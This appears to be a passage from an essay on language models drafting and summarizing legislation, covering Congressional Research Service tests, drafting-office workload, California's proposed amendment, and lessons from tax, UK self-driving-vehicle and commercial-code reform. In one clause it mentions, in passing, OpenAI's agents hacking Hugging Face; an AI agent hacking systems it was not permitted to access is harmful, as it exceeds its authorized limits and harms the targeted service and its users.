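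The number of requests has grown only slightly in the current Congress, but each request could still take longer. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber.

The House office also has an AI tool that avoids some of these errors. Its Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the US Code and returns an error if it can't place a change with confidence, whereas a chatbot will usually produce an answer anyway. Some of the office's staff are testing Microsoft Copilot for tasks such as legal research, but Charlotte Lee, who helped design the comparison tool, complained that members and interest groups can write with commercial AI while the office's attorneys can't.

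### The Congressional Research Service's test

The Congressional Research Service writes bill summaries for Congress and has a backlog of thousands. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (March 2024) reported that the service was developing five models for this work. Robert Newlen, the service's interim director at the time, hoped to start using them soon.

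On June 25, 2026, the service's director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that the service had tested six models over two years and that less than 3% of the results met its standards. FedScoop reported that the tests covered about 1,000 bills, and Legis1 reported that they produced 3,000 summaries, which means fewer than 90 summaries met the standards.

The standards were accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. If a summary had to meet all four, the pass rate could be very low even though the models often met each one. For example, a model that met each standard 42% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 3% of the time (0.42<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.03). The overall pass rate also doesn't distinguish a summary with one wrong date, which an analyst could correct in a minute, from a useless one that misrepresents the whole bill.

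Newlen has said that the service can't afford a single hallucination or bad citation. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, criticized this caution in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, telling House appropriators that no AI system could meet a standard of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". Wilson is right that a tool can make mistakes and still save time. But the service's summaries are useful partly because members can rely on them without reading the bill, so somebody would still have to check each one. It would be better to judge a tool by how long an analyst takes to correct its summary compared with writing one.

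The accounts of the hearing don't name the six models. The tests took two years, so some of the models were probably from 2024, and developers have released much stronger ones since. The result is therefore poor evidence about what models could do at the end of 2026. Newlen (2026) also said in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* that the work had so far had to rely on existing public models. The Library of Congress, which includes the research service, wants a platform where it could train models on legislative data and use confidential information. Training might improve the summaries, but a lack of confidential information can't explain many of the failures, because introduced bills are public.

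For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Congressional Research Service planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot. By the time it ends, newer versions will probably have replaced the ones tested at the start. The service is also trying AI on smaller parts of the job. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, Donfried suggested that a tool could identify which bills are going to the floor so that analysts can summarize those first.

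### Tests closer to drafting

There is less research on using language models to write bills than on using them to summarize bills. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025) describes AI in legislatures as an underexplored subject.

George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes an experiment with the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill to overhaul how the Defense Department buys equipment. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick had ChatGPT and Grok analyze the bill's provisions, suggest improvements, predict legal challenges and draft notes. An expert panel that included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee reviewed the results. It found the summaries and historical comparisons helpful, but thought the models handled political interests poorly and could not always explain gaps in their information.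 The university's account gives no error rate. The models also started from a bill that people had already written, which is easier than starting from a vague idea.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on the official reasons for 15 changes to Romanian law, running each model five times per change. The best three, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5, averaged about 4.6 out of 5 for how closely their reasoning matched the official reasons. However, other language models did the scoring. A model can also explain convincingly why a law is needed without being able to write its operative provisions.

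*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a Polish study, tested skills that matter more for those provisions. It gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written test, where candidates write a judgment, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, even though the models could search past cases and the human candidates could not. The models frequently cited statutes that don't exist or applied real ones to irrelevant points. But the examiners thought their style and language were exceptionally good, and similar errors in a bill written that well would be hard for a busy aide to catch.

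*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) also describes commercial models as still limited at drafting law but impressive at drafting private legal documents. The model it discusses by name is GPT-4, from 2023.

None of this measures how well the strongest models of late 2026 draft statutes. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to McQue that trained people and models could both look for errors in the same draft bills. A similar test of drafting could give official drafters and a current model the same instructions. Other drafters would correct the results without knowing which came from the model, and would record the errors and the hours. Some of the instructions should leave out a policy choice, such as who must report an incident, to see whether the model responds with a question about it. Wilson asked Congress for $50,000 for the House drafting office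 to try out AI tools, which might pay for a small version of this test.

### More text for the same reviewers

The most immediate concern is that models can produce text much faster than experts can review it. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, told Politico that the office had "a problem that was already at 10" and that AI would multiply it by 100. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* argues that attorneys who spend their time looking for hallucinations have less time to improve policy.

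Whether AI makes the queue longer depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. Suppose a team of attorneys has 100 hours a week and gets 20 requests that take five hours each, so it can just keep up. If AI-written drafts raise the average to seven hours, the team finishes only 14. If better models cut the average to three hours, the team could finish 33, but it would still fall behind if easier drafting doubled the number of requests to 40.

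TaxProf Blog also describes a more hopeful possibility. It attributes the trouble to using a model as the only step between an idea and a bill. Expert drafters used to question staff about their policy choices before writing anything, and a model could do some of that questioning. An aide might ask it to list what an AI incident bill leaves undecided, take the list to the legislator, and only then ask for text. This seems plausible, and it would suit offices with few experts. But it takes more effort than asking for a finished bill, and an aide in a hurry may not bother.

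Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worries about "de-skilling", where lawmakers never learn to write laws because they depend on AI. Members of Congress mostly don't write their own bills now, so the people at risk are probably aides and young attorneys. Priestley warned of a related danger in replacing entry-level lawyers. A legislature that replaced them could eventually run out of people able to check what the models produce.

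Coglianese pointed out to NPR that people have biases and limitations too, and that AI could reduce mistakes in lawmaking. Even Calo told McQue that interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might be better than some of them. A model could quickly check every cross-reference in a 300-page bill, a job that people find tedious and do badly. That is a good argument for using models to review drafts, but a weaker one for letting them write the first version, especially if nobody with legal training will read it. Priestley said policy staff were concerned that lobbyists could bypass the official drafters by handing AI-written amendments to a committee chair, though she knew of no case where this had happened.

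### Proving that a machine decided

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval. Krell told NPR that legislators could still use AI for research and for comparing and summarizing laws. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would determine whether that had happened, or how.

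Calo said that a rule like this needs to be precise about who can't use what. Suppose an aide asks a model for an incident-reporting bill, and the model's draft sets a 72-hour deadline. The aide leaves it in, the legislator skims the text, and both chambers pass the bill. One could argue that humans decided on the deadline because they voted for it, or that nobody did because nobody considered any other number. But the same is true of many provisions that lobbyists write, and Krell's amendment is aimed only at AI.

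Evidence that a language model drafted a bill would be hard to get. An aide may have deleted the chat, and drafting offices keep their correspondence with legislators confidential. The bill's text may not help much, because human drafters also write formulaically. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance on water meters and learned only afterward, from the councilman who had proposed it, that ChatGPT had written it.

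The penalty would also give a company facing a fine under an AI safety law a strong reason to demand an aide's chat history and argue that the whole law was void. Legislators might respond by hiding their use of AI even more carefully. It would be easier to require disclosure without making the law's validity depend on it. Wisconsin, for example, already publishes the drafting file for each introduced bill, and a legislature with a similar system could require the file to include any prompts and the model's replies.

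### Access to text for AI proposals

Language models help people with AI policy ideas most when the obstacle is a lack of draft text. A part-time legislator in Vermont or New Hampshire who wants a narrower alternative to a model bill can now produce one to show a committee. A small nonprofit that can't afford a lawyer can turn its recommendation into something a legislator might consider. Such drafts widen access to lawmaking even if an official drafter has to rewrite most of the text.

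The benefit is probably smaller in Congress. Members already introduce many AI bills and pass almost none, and using a chatbot doesn't get a bill a hearing or a place in a drafting team's queue. Well-funded groups can use the same tools and pay lawyers to fix the results. If the number of drafts grows and the number of attorneys doesn't, a careful proposal may have to wait while attorneys work through many poorly prepared ones.

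Models may also make AI bills more alike. Calo notes that models learn from existing laws, so they may encourage legislators to conform to past practice. AI legislation has a short history, and some of it is already obsolete. Colorado's 2024 act attracted much commentary before the state replaced it, so a model asked for a bill on AI in hiring could easily reproduce the act's definition of a "high-risk" system. A legislator who didn't know the history might introduce language that Colorado spent two years trying to fix and then abandoned.

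AI laws would regulate the companies that make the models. Priestley sees a serious risk that a company could shape its model's output to suit its policy interests. When she asked models about the harms of AI, she was surprised that they gave her evidence of risks. That is reassuring, but a bias in drafting could be much less obvious. For example, a model might tend to suggest high compute thresholds or leave out audits. A legislator could ask models from several companies to draft the same bill and compare the thresholds, penalties and exemptions, though this would miss a bias that the companies share.

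## What other fields have at the drafting stage that AI governance lacks

A language model can write a bill, but it can't settle what legislators have agreed to, and asking it ten years later to explain its wording would be of little use. Tax, automated driving and commercial law have all had people to do this work. AI governance mostly lacks them, although tax has also given up much of what it once had.

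### Tax and the conceptual markup

Members of a congressional committee normally debate and amend a bill's text in a meeting called a markup. The two tax-writing committees used to hold "conceptual" markups instead, in which members agreed on what a tax change should do and drafters wrote the text afterwards. *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (Oei and Osofsky, 2019) reports interviews with 26 government lawyers who had worked on tax legislation over four decades, and those who had served in the 1980s described how conceptual markups worked.

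The leading drafter until 1989 was Ward Hussey, who spent 43 years in the House drafting office. After a conceptual markup, he gathered the tax staff around a large table and asked them how the policy should work, why they preferred one rule to another, and what problems each would cause. He relied most on the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, a nonpartisan body that, as Cross and Gluck explain in *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, provides policy analysis, drafting help and all revenue estimates for tax bills. Hussey and a deputy, John Buckley, then wrote the text. Other staff could point out problems but did not bring their own wording, and one interviewee recalled that Hussey would literally throw people out of the room.

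A tax credit for rehabilitating buildings shows what the drafters contributed. Congress had not specified how much of a building an owner could demolish before the work stopped being a rehabilitation. As one interviewee remembered it, Hussey and Buckley came up with a rule that the owner must keep three walls. The number was fairly arbitrary, but it gave tax officials a clear standard to enforce.

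The European Commission has since written a similar rule for AI. Its 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as a provider in its own right only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. A company that used 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to modify a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would be at 22%, below the threshold. California's act leaves unclear how it would treat the same company.

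The House Ways and Means Committee gave up the conceptual markup in the mid-1990s, when its chairman, Bill Archer, began requiring statutory text beforehand. The Senate Finance Committee kept it in theory, but drafters now prepare text before its markups too. Some of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said the House change made the process longer and forced staff to choose more of the wording before members had given any guidance. It also led staff to seek more drafting help from lobbyists.

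Other parts of the tax drafting system also weakened. TaxProf Blog summarizes research by the law professor George Yin, who found that the Ways and Means staff shrank sharply after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. He also found that the Joint Committee's staff began spending more time on revenue estimates and less on helping to form legislation. The Internal Revenue Service no longer has the division that routinely commented on draft tax laws, and drafters don't necessarily ask the agency how it would administer a new provision.

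The interviewees were describing their own profession, sometimes decades later, and we can't tell from their memories whether the old method produced better laws. The method could also fail when it mattered most. One interviewee said that at the end of a session, staff from several offices would draft parts of a gigantic bill and the official drafters would give it only "a cursory look". The tax code is also hard to read. Most of the interviewees thought readability unimportant so long as the meaning was accurate, because they were writing for tax experts and software companies. Finally, a few unelected people made significant policy choices in private, which would be hard to defend for a law on frontier AI.

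The useful part of the method is the order of work. Hussey would have asked what an AI bill was for before drafting it, and an aide who brings a drafter a finished bill has skipped that stage.

### Self-driving vehicles in Britain

The British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission for advice on the law of self-driving vehicles more than five years before it introduced a bill. Both commissions are independent public bodies that review areas of law and recommend reforms.

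| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Government asks the commissions for a review |
| November 2018, October 2019, December 2020 | Commissions publish three consultation papers |
| January 2022 | Commissions publish their report, with 75 recommendations |
| August 2022 | Government responds |
| November 2023 | Government introduces a bill |
| May 2024 | The bill becomes the Automated Vehicles Act |
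| Second half of 2027 | Government plans to finish putting the act into effect |

The commissions received 404 written responses and held more than 350 meetings, according to the Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles*. They published an analysis of the responses to each of the first two papers before issuing the next one, so critics could check how their objections had been dealt with. The third consultation tested proposals for the whole system. It closed on March 18, 2021, according to the Scottish Law Commission's *Automated vehicles*. The commissions published no draft bill with their report. Government lawyers wrote the bill later, after most of the policy had been through several rounds of criticism.

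Responsibility was one of the hardest problems. Traffic law assumes that a vehicle has a human driver, which makes it hard to say who is responsible when a self-driving car runs a red light while its owner reads in the front seat. The commissions recommended removing criminal responsibility from the person in the seat and creating new legal roles for companies, and the act does both. According to the official notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), regulated entities take on liability for how the vehicle drives, and drivers are immune from prosecution over it while the automated features are engaged. Frontier AI laws have no settled way to assign responsibility for a model that one company trains, another modifies and a third runs.

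The commissions left some choices to ministers, including the safety standard for vehicles. They recommended a transparent process for setting it, and ministers then consulted and chose the level of a careful and competent human driver, which is safer than the average driver. This seems sensible, since lawyers can design a process for approving vehicles but have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable.

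The government responded in *Connected and automated mobility 2025* (2022) and committed to new legislation. It accepted "the majority" of the recommendations, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026). The government doesn't seem to have published an exact count of those that reached the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The official notes on the act describe it in one part as implementing the review's recommendations and in another as "largely" reflecting them.

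The drawback is that this process is slow. The review alone took almost four years, longer than the time between the release of ChatGPT and the day OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The act will take full effect more than nine years after the government asked for advice, and the detailed statement of safety principles is still to come. If a legislature regulated frontier models on the same timetable, the products its law covered would probably no longer exist.

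### How commercial law gets repaired

Unlike tax and automated driving, the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales, loans and payments in the American states, has a permanent board that maintains its text. Its two sponsors, the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute, set up the Permanent Editorial Board in 1961. The board follows court decisions and business practice, publishes commentaries on disputed points and recommends amendments. Each section of the code also has an official comment that explains its purpose, and judges often rely on these comments even though they aren't binding.

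Sometimes explaining existing law is enough, and no legislature has to act. After the 2008 financial crisis, courts in thousands of foreclosures had to decide who was entitled to enforce a mortgage loan that banks had sold several times. In 2011 the Permanent Editorial Board for the Uniform Commercial Code published a report on how the code's existing rules answered the question.

Other problems require new text. A lender who takes a farmer's equipment as security files a public notice under the farmer's name, so that other lenders can find it. The code required the debtor's name but did not specify which form of an individual's name to use. In a 2004 Kansas case, a lender had filed under "Terry" for a farmer whose legal name was Terrance, and a bankruptcy appeals panel held the notice ineffective. In 2010 the code's sponsors approved amendments that let states tie the required name to the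 one on a driver's license, and most states had put them into effect by mid-2013.

That repair took nine years, so this system isn't fast either. But somebody was responsible for noticing that the word "name" was causing trouble and proposing the same fix to every state.

Tax law lacks such a routine, and its errors can be hard to fix. Congress can pass a "technical corrections" bill to fix drafting errors, but Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said members try to attach unrelated provisions to it. Some members might oppose an obvious correction because they disliked the original law and hoped its flaws would lead to a larger reform. One interviewee guessed that it could take hundreds of hours to pass a more readable version of a single section, even with its meaning unchanged. Drafters therefore tend to add exceptions to an old rule rather than replace it.

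### A neutral body for AI

AI governance might lack several things these fields have, most obviously a permanent, neutral body that knows the subject and helps legislators settle policy before anyone drafts a bill. Congress has no AI equivalent of the Joint Committee on Taxation, and the Uniform Law Commission has no general AI act in progress.

Britain has a suitable body in the Law Commission. Its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) lists 83 staff, core funding of £5.16 million and 18 projects under way. The commission normally agrees its final policy before it instructs parliamentary counsel to draft a bill, and it employs its own counsel. In July 2025 it published a discussion paper meant to help identify which areas of law most need reform because of AI. It has since started a project on product liability, planned another on automated decisions by public bodies, and finished one on drones,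 air taxis and automated air traffic control. None of these projects is mainly about frontier model developers. A minister could refer that subject to the commission, but ministers who can't agree whether they want a frontier AI law may not want an independent body to recommend one.

The most specialized organization in the field is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a nonprofit that researches AI law, advises governments and companies, and runs fellowships for people entering the field. Its core staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025 (LawAI, 2026), which is substantial for such a narrow subject, and its director advised the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models. But LawAI takes positions on policy. In August 2026 Mackenzie Arnold, who manages its US work, called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate serious incidents. Arnold may well be right,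 but a legislator who opposes those measures is unlikely to see LawAI as neutral, as both parties can see a congressional office. LawAI also relies on grants, and funders can lose interest in a subject, which Congress rarely does with the tax code.

Legislators could settle policy before the text is drafted without creating a new institution. A committee considering incident-reporting rules could vote on a single page of choices, such as whether a company must report a break-in that injures nobody and whether the law covers models used only in-house. Official drafters would then write the text. California's expert working group did part of this in 2025, but it mostly set out principles, so legislators still had to make nearly all the specific choices while amending the bill.

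### Checking and explaining the words

AI bills also need reviewers who understand both statutes and machine learning. A sample provision published by LawAI illustrates why. It would delay a regulation until AI can cheaply do the work of complying with it. A law on exporting risky models, for example, would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system could tell which models the law covered. The system would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each.

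LawAI acknowledges that nothing in the text forces the Secretary to make the determination, so an administration hostile to the law could delay it indefinitely. A lawyer would spot that problem, and a statistician might notice that the provision doesn't specify which models the system must be tested on. Suppose the system screens 10,000 models, of which the law covers only ten. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would flag about 100 models that the law doesn't cover and about ten that it does. It would pass the test in the statute even though roughly nine out of ten of its warnings were wrong.

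Several fellowship programs put people with technical training into legislatures. TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, and the California Council on Science and Technology places scientists with the state legislature for a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who work on AI and other emerging technologies in Congress and federal agencies. Much of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and critics have objected that this gives a funder worried about catastrophic risk too much influence over policy. Turnover also limits these programs, because fellows who learn how a bill goes wrong often leave within a year or two, whereas Hussey stayed for 43 years.

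University clinics have even higher turnover. At Boston University, for example, law students in a drafting clinic write bills for Massachusetts legislators. A clinic can do careful research for a legislator who has no staff, but a bill may need attention for several years, and the students change with the academic calendar.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with permanent technical staff. It would have separate majority and minority teams and some shared nonpartisan experts. Its main job would be to help Congress decide whether the executive branch could use particular AI systems for sensitive work such as criminal investigations. The article argues that Congress's existing support agencies are not enough for this, and that Congress shouldn't depend on experts who work for the president. The same staff could presumably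 answer a drafter's questions about training or testing, though the article doesn't propose that. Congress is unlikely to create the office soon. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and has never replaced it.

The reasons for choosing particular words are easier to preserve. LawAI and the University of Cambridge have started the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law, which covers the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models one by one. Where a provision is ambiguous, contributors set out the strongest arguments on each side. This will be useful to regulators and companies, but the contributors are scholars explaining what a phrase might mean. The people who negotiated the Act could have recorded what they meant, as the official comments do for the Uniform Commercial Code.

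State legislatures could write more official comments with little effort. Two sentences could have explained what counts as "discovering" an incident under California's law. If the sponsors disagreed about the meaning, they would have found out while drafting the comment, before a court had to decide.

### Administering and repairing AI laws

Britain already had agencies ready to carry out the Automated Vehicles Act. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* lists the bodies involved, including the agencies for driver licensing, vehicle standards and vehicle certification. Drafters of AI bills usually have to choose between an agency that knows little about AI and one that doesn't exist yet. California sends incident reports to its emergency services office, which is used to dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. New York created a new office, which couldn't advise the drafters on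 how many or what kinds of reports it could realistically handle because it didn't exist yet. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical staff but no statutory powers.

Nobody is responsible for maintaining AI laws across states after they are enacted. If a New York court finds that a definition in the state's frontier law doesn't work, legislators in California, which has a similar law, may hear about it from a lobbyist or a journalist, or not at all. The multistate group of legislators that produced the Colorado and Connecticut bills helped its members write compatible text, which is easier than maintaining the laws afterward.

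Even the updates that California's Department of Technology recommends each year will need a bill, and anyone can try to use that bill to reopen the whole law. Britain partly addresses this problem with a special parliamentary procedure for measures that all the main parties support in principle. Twelve Law Commission bills have become law this way since 2009, including the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which confirmed that things such as crypto-tokens can be property even if they don't fit the traditional categories.

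A state could have a similar procedure for correcting AI laws, in which any legislator could remove an item from the bill by objecting to it. The procedure could fix the mismatch between SB 53's two definitions of a critical safety incident, if that was a mistake, but couldn't be used to lower the compute threshold, because somebody would object. New Zealand already uses an annual bill of this sort for minor corrections to its statutes.

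### Whether drafting is the bottleneck

All of this assumes that AI governance suffers from a shortage of good drafting. Few people in the field seem to have argued this in print. The complaints about too few drafters come mainly from drafting offices and small jurisdictions, and they concern bills on every subject. When LawAI's proposal for congressional approval reaches a difficult definition, the line between testing a government AI system and deploying it, the article calls this "a manageable legislative drafting task" and moves on. (It may be less manageable than it sounds. A police department that tries out a system on real suspects is arguably doing both.)

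There is also a strong case that AI governance already has enough draft text. State legislators introduce far more AI bills than they pass, and most of the well-known proposals, from licensing developers to preempting state laws, have been drafted as legislation at some point. The Center for AI Policy wrote a complete bill on advanced AI and could not find a member of Congress to introduce it. British ministers have some of the world's best legislative drafters but still have no frontier AI bill, because they disagree about whether to have one. Legislators also disagree about the facts. If one thinks that models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations could kill thousands of people and another thinks the danger is science fiction, better evidence might help them agree, but better wording will not.

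The comparison with self-driving vehicles is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Ministers asked for that review because they wanted the industry to grow, and companies wanted a law because traffic rules written for human drivers stood in their way. This agreement between ministers and companies may explain the project's success better than the consultations do. Frontier developers lack that incentive because they can already release their models without a new law.

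Governments have implemented 171 of the Law Commission's 262 law reform reports at least in part, or 65%, by its own count. That is far above the 12% of state AI bills that became law in 2025, but the two rates measure very different things. The commission chooses its projects partly by whether they suit a non-political body, which rules out many of the hardest subjects. Even careful work on a contentious subject may not lead to reform. In 2006 the commission called the law of murder and manslaughter a "rickety structure set upon shaky foundations" and recommended reforms, which the government declined to make. The commission is now reviewing that law again and reports that the problems are largely unchanged.

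This objection is mostly right about the biggest fights. Governor Newsom would probably have vetoed SB 1047 even if it had been perfectly drafted, since he objected to its whole approach. But a bill's wording also affects whether legislators agree. Suppose most members of a committee want AI companies to report dangerous incidents, and the bill applies to anyone who "operates" a model. Hospitals, banks and universities all operate models, so their lobbyists oppose the bill at the hearing, even though nobody meant it to apply to them. The sponsor can narrow the wording, but by then some members have promised to vote no and the session may be nearly over.

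One of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees explained that members of Congress mostly ignore the statutory language of tax bills until the people pressing for a provision warn that a particular phrase would defeat its purpose. The member then wants the phrase removed. Staff sometimes keep the text from members until late in the process so that it won't leak to lobbyists, which shows how much damage they think wording can do.

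There are signs that unclear drafting has hurt AI legislation too. Vagueness was one of the complaints about New York's RAISE Act, and Colorado's legislators couldn't agree on how to reword their 2024 AI act. Industry also pressured both states' governors, so clearer text might not have saved either act, but it would have removed a respectable reason for opposing them.

Clear text can also lose votes. Two legislators may both support a duty to take "reasonable" precautions because each expects a different interpretation from the courts, and a drafter who insists on a definition could end the alliance. A conceptual markup would carry the same risk. Some bills would fail sooner, which would be a loss for anyone who thinks a vague AI law is better than none.

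Nobody appears to have studied how many AI bills failed because of their wording, so any estimate is a guess. Wording probably matters little when powerful companies are determined to stop a bill. It is likely to matter more for narrower bills with few committed opponents, such as those on incident reports or whistleblowers, because an avoidable drafting mistake can create opposition.

The case for maintaining laws that have already passed is stronger because it doesn't depend on winning that argument. California, New York and Illinois chose to regulate frontier developers. An editorial board of a few lawyers and engineers could start publishing comments on the three laws and suggesting matching corrections without any legislature's permission.
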